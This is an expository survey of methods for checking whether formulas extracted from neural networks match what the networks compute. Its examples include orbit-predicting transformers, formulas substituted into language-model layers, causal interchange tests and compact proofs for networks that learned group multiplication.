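*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a study of planetary orbits, reports formulas that change from sample to sample. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights and biases on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network each bin as a separate symbol, much as the modular addition networks received numbers. The network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. Its average squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

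They then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a new task: predicting the strength of the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. The fine-tuning data came from 9,000 two-body systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems, so that the network had some information about every system. They made the task easier still by testing on the points that most resembled the training examples.

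PySR then searched for a formula that gave the predicted force in terms of the two masses and the distance. The library contained +, ×, 1/x, sin, cos and exp, and the maximum size was 20. Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions. The true law is m₁m₂/r², and the search returned these, up to a constant factor:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
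| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

A bad search could produce nonsensical formulas from good predictions, so a control experiment replaced the transformer with an "oracle". The oracle received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the known forces in the two most similar states. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The library, sample size and search were therefore adequate, and the transformer's predictions cannot have followed Newton's law closely.

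The five formulas are more likely to be poor fits to one complicated function than five different laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but as they describe the procedure, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function (although the caption of their table suggests a separate fine-tuning for each sample). They also publish no figures for how well each formula fits the predictions. Three of the formulas leave out the distance and vary by less than a factor of two whatever the masses are, because the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The true force varies by a factor of more than a billion across the systems they simulated.

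The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass directly, while the transformer had to infer it from two force values per test system. The force is proportional to this mass, but a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that m₁ cancelled in the graph networks, so the positions contain almost no information about it.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move visibly, so their orbits reveal the masses. The sizes of the two orbits give the ratio of the masses, and the period gives their total. Even so, the search returned m₁/exp(r) instead of Newton's law.

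### Smoothness, stability and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law and trace the failure to three choices in its design.

The first is the use of bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. To test how well the published network had learned this layout, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a linear formula fitted to predict some quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances accurately, let alone their inverse squares. More bins make the problem worse. In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times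 as much training data to learn the positions equally well. Using the coordinates themselves as inputs avoids the problem.

Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. When the network predicts a long path, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size Liu and colleagues tested.

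The network still had no accurate representation of force until they also shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one when the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

With a context of two positions, the network has to supply the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues probed both networks for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse, and report these approximate R² values:

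| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first network is called Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network predicted long paths more accurately, so choosing the best predictor would have selected the network that represented force less well.

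Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn to represent force when its inputs and context favour it, but this does not answer the question about the original transformer. They did not extract a formula, and they point out that probing can find only what researchers already know to look for. Their simulation did not vary the mass of the sun or the planet, so the force depended only on position. It is unknown whether such a network would learn the product m₁m₂.

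### What a search after fine-tuning can show

Fine-tuning raises a further difficulty because it changes the network under study. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applies linear probes to a network's activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow set of orbits. The probes could recover speed and distance before fine-tuning but did so much less well afterwards, while mass remained recoverable. The paper argues that the fine-tuned network could no longer express the inverse-square law because it had lost the distance. That is a little too strong, since a quantity that a linear probe can't recover may still be present in another form. Even so, the result means that a strange force law found after fine-tuning may be a product of the fine-tuning.

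A search of this kind also works only if the variables in the formula determine the network's output. If the network has no good estimate of r or m₂, two inputs with the same masses and distance can produce different outputs, and no function of m₁, m₂ and r can match both. The search will still return a formula. A tester can check for this problem in advance by finding pairs of inputs with nearly equal values of the three variables and comparing the network's outputs. If the outputs differ widely, no formula in those variables will fit them well, regardless of its length.

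The orbit study therefore supports the conclusion that the fine-tuned network did not predict forces by Newton's law on the tested points. The five formulas are weak evidence of how it predicted them instead, and even weaker evidence about the network before fine-tuning, when it had not yet been trained to predict forces.

### Formulas that run forward in time

The remaining test is to replace the component with the formula. Small errors that looked harmless in isolation can then add up, especially when the component predicts a rate of change and a simulation uses it thousands of times. If a formula for speed is always 0.01 too high, the position is wrong by 0.1 after ten seconds. If a second formula is wrong by 0.02 but the error changes sign every tenth of a second, the position is never wrong by more than 0.002, even though the error in speed at each instant is twice as large.

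Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, met this problem while looking for ways to make a control system break its safety requirements. The system keeps a magnet floating above a coil. They trained a network to predict how the magnet's motion changes and distilled it into formulas of different sizes. The formula of size 30 fitted the derivatives best, but the formula of size 23 had the lowest error when they simulated whole trajectories.

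They therefore chose the formula by its trajectories, and rejected candidates that became unstable in simulation or ignored the control signal. The trajectory error compares the formula with recordings of the system, so it measures accuracy. To test output fidelity in the same way, they would have had to simulate the network from the same starting points and compare its trajectories with the formula's.

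An optimiser then searched for control signals that would make the formula violate the requirements. Such a search can easily find violations caused by errors in the formula, so Kötz and colleagues replayed every violation on the system itself. In one example, the formula predicted a safety margin of −2.13 and the actual margin was −2.01, both violations because they are negative.

### When the formula beats the network

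In Tan and colleagues' Lorenz experiment, the formulas replaced the MLP between two linear layers. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted rates of change on held-out data from the same trajectory as the training data. The variance of the true rates was about 8,600.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Original network | 8.2 |
| With formulas in place of the MLP | 15.7 |
| With formulas, after fine-tuning | 12.7 |

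These errors are measured against the data. Tan and colleagues do not report the difference between the formulas and the network, but it can be bounded using the first two errors. Their square roots are about 2.9 and 4.0, so the typical difference must be between 1.1 and 6.8. Even the upper limit is only 7% of the standard deviation of the rates, so output fidelity was high on this trajectory.

On 200 trajectories with other starting points, the version with formulas had a much lower error than the network. As with the dark matter formula, this is evidence of accuracy but also evidence against output fidelity, because a formula that matched the network would have made the same mistakes. It is hard to judge how much the formulas differ from the network, since even a tiny difference in the rates grows exponentially in a chaotic system. Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had learned piecemeal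 rules that suited one trajectory. If so, the formulas left those rules out, and an engineer who studied the formulas would not learn where the network goes wrong.

A formula distilled from a network can inherit the network's errors. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) distilled networks that had learned constitutive laws, the parts of a physical model that describe how a material behaves. The ratio of the formula's error to the network's error, both measured against the true law, was close to 1. This ratio alone doesn't prove that the formula copied the network. If the true value is 10, a network that gives 12 and a formula that gives 8 are equally wrong but 4 apart. The paper therefore also measured the gap between formula and network directly. The gap was much smaller than the network's own error, which showed that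 the formulas had inherited the network's mistakes. When noise in the data made the networks much worse, the formulas got worse too.

The last row of the Lorenz table is uninformative about the formulas' fidelity because, after inserting them, Tan and colleagues held them fixed and trained the linear layers around them for another 200 passes through the data. This is a sensible way to build a better predictor, but it lets the surrounding layers adapt to the formulas' errors. For example, if a formula always gave twice the output of the component it replaced, the next layer could halve its weights and hide the error. A substitution test of fidelity has to leave the rest of the network unchanged so that such errors affect the results.

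### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is a larger substitution test with useful controls. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is

exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text. The table shows how much each kind of change added.

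| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

In the second column, the original layer still ran, but with the 32 compressed inputs and 8 compressed outputs. In the third, the layer was skipped. Because the formulas did better than skipping the layers, Tan and colleagues conclude that the formulas capture the layers' behaviour.

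The formulas restore only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. Skipping the layer worsens performance by 0.57, and replacing it with the formulas still worsens it by 0.44. Some of that fifth may come from the layer's average output rather than the formulas. The compression works on deviations from the average, so the average is added back afterward, whereas skipping the layer removes it. The study doesn't compare the formulas with a control that always outputs the average or with a linear function of the same 32 inputs, either of which would show how much the formulas add.

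The formulas raise perplexity by 0.44 and compression alone raises it by 0.45, but these similar increases don't establish that the formulas match the compressed layer. Perplexity summarises the whole model's predictions, so two different changes to one layer can raise it by the same amount. With ten layers changed, the increases are 20 and 59, so the formulas must be computing something different from the compressed layers. One possible reason for the gap is that each change shifts the inputs to later layers, and a short formula's output may change less sharply on unfamiliar inputs than the original layer's does. A direct test would compare each formula's outputs with those of the layer it replaced.

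The averages also look better because Tan and colleagues chose the layers whose replacement did the least damage, all ten of them from the middle of the model. When they replaced only the second layer, compression added 4.8 to the perplexity and the formulas added 1,982. The library included 1/x and exp, which can produce enormous outputs on inputs slightly outside the fitted range, so the formulas may again have failed on inputs outside that range.

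The method is still unproven as a way to speed up a language model. Tan and colleagues report that no open model of similar size offers a better combination of speed and perplexity than their versions with one to seven replaced layers, but their own measurements contradict this for five or more layers. With five layers replaced, Qwen processes about 5,300 tokens per second at a perplexity of 14.21, while an unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes about 6,050 at the same perplexity.

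## Testing the formula against the network's internal computation

As the two ways of multiplying showed, a formula can match all of a network's outputs without describing its steps. A logical example makes the tests for this easier to follow. Take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and write [x₁ = x₂] for 1 if the two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. Two formulas ask different questions about them:

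A: does [x₁ = x₂] equal [x₃ = x₄]?
B: does [x₁ = x₃] equal [x₂ = x₄]?

Each formula returns yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the formulas agree on all 16 inputs. A tester has to look at a network's intermediate steps to find out which formula it uses.

The following network is simplified from an example that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its first layer has four neurons:

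n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), n₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), n₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The sum n₁ + n₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, which is 0 if the first two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Likewise, n₃ + n₄ equals |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes the absolute difference between the two sums, and the network outputs yes if this difference is zero. Of formulas A and B, only A describes these steps.

### Variance explained

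The easiest test is to measure how well the formula's intermediate values predict the network's activations. Here [x₁ = x₂] predicts n₁ + n₂ with an R² of 1, and [x₁ = x₃] is uncorrelated with n₁ + n₂, so the test supports formula A.

A high R² means a value is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Suppose a neuron computes h = 10u + v, where u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the next layer subtracts 10u and uses only v. The formula h = 10u explains 99% of the neuron's variance but misses the only part that affects the output. The modular addition networks had a milder version of this problem. Each neuron's main wave explained nearly all of its variance, but the small secondary waves still changed the form of the scores.

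### Removing what the formula leaves out

Ablation means overwriting part of a network's activations while it runs. If the formula treats a component as irrelevant, overwriting that component should change nothing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this test on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. In their explanation, the order of the numbers does not affect the network's attention. They zeroed the component through which order could affect it, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

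The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. If a neuron always outputs 2.5 and the next layer's bias cancels it, setting the neuron to zero could change every answer, although the neuron carries no information about the input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons much like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by testing it on choosing the right capital city from two options. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 from question to question. Zeroing these neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, so the drop from zeroing is weak evidence that they hold facts about capitals.

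Ablation can also make an important component look irrelevant. If a network computes max(u, v) and the neurons holding u and v contain the same positive number, removing either neuron has no effect, but removing both ruins the answer. The result also depends on what the ablation measures. Zhong and colleagues dismissed the secondary waves after an ablation that measured accuracy but not how far the right answer scored above the others.

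### Swapping values between inputs

In a more demanding test, testers run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input. They then make the matching change in the formula and compare the results.

Suppose we run the small network on the input (1, 1, 0, 0), for which both pairs are equal and the answer is yes. We then replace the values of n₁ and n₂ with those from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. In formula A, [x₁ = x₂] changes from 1 to 0 while [x₃ = x₄] stays at 1, so the predicted answer is no. In the network, n₁ + n₂ changes to 1 while n₃ + n₄ stays at 0, and the answer is no, as predicted.

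Formula B fails the test no matter where in the first layer the tester looks for its intermediate values. All four neurons are zero for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but the intermediate value [x₁ = x₃] is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so no function of the four neurons can compute it.

If every such swap has the same effect in the formula and the network, the formula is a causal abstraction of the network. The definition requires stating how activations translate into the formula's intermediate values, and the result can depend heavily on who chooses that translation and how. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

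Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the reverse prediction that certain swaps should make no difference. According to formula A, it matters only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, so a tester can replace n₁ and n₂ from an input starting (1, 0) with those from an input starting (0, 1). The activations change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, but their sum stays the same, and so does the answer. A vague enough explanation can pass this test, because an explanation that treats every detail of the input as important permits no swaps that could contradict it.

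*Position* (2026) lists three unstated assumptions of swapping tests. The chosen components must include every path that matters, the swap must not activate a normally dormant path, and the measured output must reflect the property of interest. The second is hard to guarantee because a swap can combine activations that never occur together on a real input.

### The dispute over group multiplication

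Two research teams used these kinds of evidence to study the same networks and explained them differently. The networks had learned to multiply in a finite group, which is a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers from 0 to 58 under addition mod 59. The main example was S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The product xy means performing y and then x, and the order usually matters. With 120 choices each for x and y, there are 14,400 possible questions. The network has the same form as the simplest modular addition network, except that it has separate tables for x and y and a bias for each answer.

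Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the networks with representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. One simple representation of S₅ uses 5×5 matrices of zeros and ones that rearrange the five entries of a list. Rearranging the entries never changes their sum, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part and a four-dimensional part that cannot be split further. In their account, the network converts x and y to matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer z. With the 5×5 matrices, the comparison would count how many entries xy and z send to the same place, which is five for the right answer and at most three for a wrong one.

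Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that each neuron instead corresponds to a set of answers, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to place 3. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. The neuron's input is close to zero when the right answer is in its set. Otherwise, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of answers outside the set. Together, many neurons single out the right answer.

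Wu and colleagues found that both teams were right about individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The first team did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The second did not specify how strongly a neuron responds when the right answer is outside its set, which is needed to determine whether the network will choose the right answer.

Their own formula is short for the four-dimensional representation. Write y(j) for the place to which y sends object j, and x⁻¹(i) for the place from which x sends an object to i. The network gives each of the five places a number, a(1) to a(5). There is a neuron for every pair (i, j), which makes 25, and its output is

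ReLU(a(x⁻¹(i)) − a(y(j))).

The neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends j to i. If xy really does send j to i, then x⁻¹(i) and y(j) are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron is silent. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the score of z is therefore

−Σⱼ ReLU(a(x⁻¹(z(j))) − a(y(j))).

For the right answer, every term is zero. For a wrong answer, the first numbers in the five brackets are the second numbers in a different order. If the five numbers all differ, at least one bracket must be positive, so a wrong answer always scores lower. With the numbers 1 to 5, swapping places 1 and 5 in the right answer gives a score of −4, and swapping places 1 and 2 gives −1.

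The formula also explains why networks learn another four-dimensional representation of S₅ much less often, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete set for that representation needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

Stander and colleagues had changed their networks in several ways and found results consistent with the coset account, so these causal tests did not expose its gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated the changes on networks that add mod 53. The coset account cannot be true of those networks, because 53 is prime and the 53 elements cannot be divided into smaller blocks of equal size. The table gives the average share of correct answers over 128 networks of each kind.

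| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The changes have much the same effects in both columns, so the results are not strong evidence for cosets. A causal test can help choose between explanations only if they predict different results.

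### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. A good explanation should let someone prove how accurate the network is with less work than trying every input. Wu and colleagues apply this idea, known as a compact proof, in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, with constants taken from the real network.
2. Calculate its margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
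3. Use the differences between the two networks' weights to limit how much smaller the real network's lead could be.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

The second step is quick if the explanation reveals a symmetry. In the idealised S₅ network, the score of z depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 questions and needs calculating only once. With the numbers 1 to 5, the margin is 1. If the real network's margin on a question can be at most 0.6 smaller, it is at least 0.4 and the answer is right. If it could be 1.3 smaller, the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer, although the network may still give one.

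The third step adds up the possible errors of the neurons. Suppose that a neuron has the input s and the output weight u in the real network, and s′ and u′ in the idealised one. Because ReLU never enlarges a difference,

|u·ReLU(s) − u′·ReLU(s′)| ≤ |u − u′|·|s| + |u′|·|s − s′|.

For s = 3, s′ = 3.2, u = 2 and u′ = 2.1, the right side is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. Wu and colleagues use a version of this inequality that covers all neurons together.

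If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network is far from the real one and the guaranteed accuracy falls towards zero, but the guarantee is still true. Gross and colleagues compare the procedure to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their worst possible values instead of to zeros or averages.

### What the proofs showed for S₅

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, all of which answered every question correctly. Their proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every question. The time saved is too small to matter in practice, but it measures how much of the computation the explanation has replaced.

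Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. Their coset-based proof guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, because the possible errors were much larger than the margin. This does not refute the coset account, and they concede that they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

Inspection showed that 45 of the 55 networks without a 95% guarantee did not fit the new explanation. In some, the numbers a(1) to a(5) differed from neuron to neuron. In others, neurons for some of the pairs were missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral. The published averages imply that the guarantee was close to zero for all 45. The other ten fit the explanation only loosely, and their guarantees must have averaged between 54% and 77%.

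All 45 poorly explained networks still have the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues described, and they answer every question correctly, so they would have passed output tests and checks of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues looked for what was different about these networks because the proofs had failed. They also found larger weights and a higher training error in the networks where the numbers varied between neurons. Their explanation covers about half of the networks trained on this one group.

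### The error of the numerical integral

Yip and colleagues used the same approach to test their account of modular addition, in which the sum over neurons approximates an integral. Measuring the error on every input takes p² runs, so they wanted an upper bound on the error that they could calculate directly from the weights, in time proportional to the number of neurons.

Each neuron corresponds to a rectangle whose height matches the curve at the neuron's phase. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so at a distance t from that phase, the rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most 2t. If the rectangle has width w and is centred on the phase, the error in its area is at most w²/2, which is 0.00125 for a width of 0.05. The bound is larger if the phase is off-centre. Yip and colleagues added up the bounds for all the rectangles, added another for output phases that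 are not exactly twice the input phases, and divided the total by the average size of the integral.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are 10 to 16 times as large as the errors, partly because the method adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign. In the actual sum, a rectangle that is too high on one side of its phase is often too low on the other, and the two errors cancel. Even 128 equal neurons with perfectly spaced phases would get a limit of about 18% from this method, although their actual error would be close to zero. The uneven spacing of the real phases adds the rest. Crowded stretches of the circle partly make up for nearby gaps, but Yip and colleagues have no quick way to calculate by how much.

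They repeated the calculation for the 100 networks without mismatched frequencies. Where the actual errors were below 10%, the median proven limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive limit, so the explanation makes the limit tighter. These limits are evidence about how the neurons compute the integral, but they don't guarantee the network's accuracy, because an error of 40% could change many answers.

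### Why larger networks are harder

The same looseness is the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger networks. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proofs for their transformers, which pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that gives the correct answer on certain lists with at most three different numbers must also do so on mixtures of those lists. This reduces the number of cases a proof has to check from about 17 million to a few hundred thousand, and using the explanation in more detail reduces it further.

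| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut saves a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The later ones save much less and lose far more. The last row uses the same network and explanation as the row above, and differs only in having a worse method of limiting the leftover errors.

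Leftover errors are a problem because a proof has to allow for the largest possible error in anything the explanation does not cover. If 100 neurons each have an unexplained error of 0.01 in either direction, the errors could add up to as much as 1, although with random signs the total would typically be about 0.1. These worst cases multiply across layers. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and then combined their worst possible errors, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up.

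Gross and colleagues tested one-layer transformers with no MLP. Yip and colleagues extended the method to an MLP, and Wu and colleagues to group multiplication, but both used networks with a single hidden layer. Gross and colleagues leave larger networks to future work and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. ARC also uses such estimates to judge explanations of its AlgZoo networks.

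### Several explanations for one network

A further difficulty is that incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps, including

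(x or y) and not (x and y),
(x and not y) or (y and not x).

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to groups of neurons so that every swap gave the predicted result. They also deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 smaller networks that still computed XOR, each of which could be consistently read as a set of logical steps in 536 ways on average. With five neurons per hidden layer instead of two, the median number of successful matches grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful match.

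However, the test is rather weak because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, which leaves only 16 pairs of inputs to swap between. The number of explanations fell, though not to one, when the networks had to compute up to four logical functions at once. This suggests that richer tasks rule out more explanations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation between activations and an algorithm's steps can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof relies on some conditions, most importantly that no layer loses information about the input.

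The small network from the beginning of this section shows how a translation can change the explanation. Its first layer contains P = [x₁ = x₂] and Q = [x₃ = x₄], and the second layer compares them. Now describe the first layer by P and R instead, where R is 1 if P equals Q. No information is lost, because Q can be recovered from P and R. But R is already the answer, so in this description the first layer solves the whole problem and the second merely passes on the result. Swapping R between inputs changes the answer exactly as this account predicts. Geiger and colleagues use a similar change of variables as an example of a legitimate translation. A rule that allowed only linear translations would exclude it, since R is not a linear function of the four neurons. (Formula B remains excluded under any translation, because the first layer has lost the information it needs.)

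Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, the swaps gave the predicted result 100% of the time, even in untrained language models with random weights. In those models, the translation must be performing the computation that the algorithm attributes to the network. Linear translations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

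*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable because the same network can be described at different levels of detail. This is true, but Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts between explanations of the same kind and at the same level. They also raise the possibility that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps people predict and control the network. That may satisfy an engineer, but it doesn't establish which steps the network takes.

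Geiger and colleagues argue that what a network computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction, and one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports them. The flexible translation generalised to new sentences with names from the training data, but failed when the names were also new. Held-out data therefore has to differ from the training data in the relevant way, in this case by including new names, to reveal such a failure.

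Formulas derived by hand are less prone to this problem if the analyst chooses a simple translation before testing. For modular addition, the translation is a Fourier transform, which is linear. The formula then predicted results that nobody had used to derive it, such as which replacements for ReLU would preserve the network's answers.

Several explanations can be parts of a single one. Yavuz asked language models two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, before naming the villain, Scar. Inserting the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero often changed the answer to the hero's name. The whole group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This doesn't mean the model has two separate mechanisms, because the neurons'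 effects nearly add up and a single sum describes them all. If 12 neurons each reduce the right answer's lead of 4 by 1, for example, any four can cancel it. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also reduced the lead substantially.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the dispute over finite groups to illustrate why researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because they favor explanations with several virtues, including accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi is also an author of the S₅ proofs.) An elaborate translation should do badly by this standard, since checking it takes computing time. But a compact proof guarantees only the network's accuracy, and two incompatible explanations could both lead to good guarantees for the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also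 ask whether an explanation succeeds on data not used to construct it, and whether small changes would make it worse.
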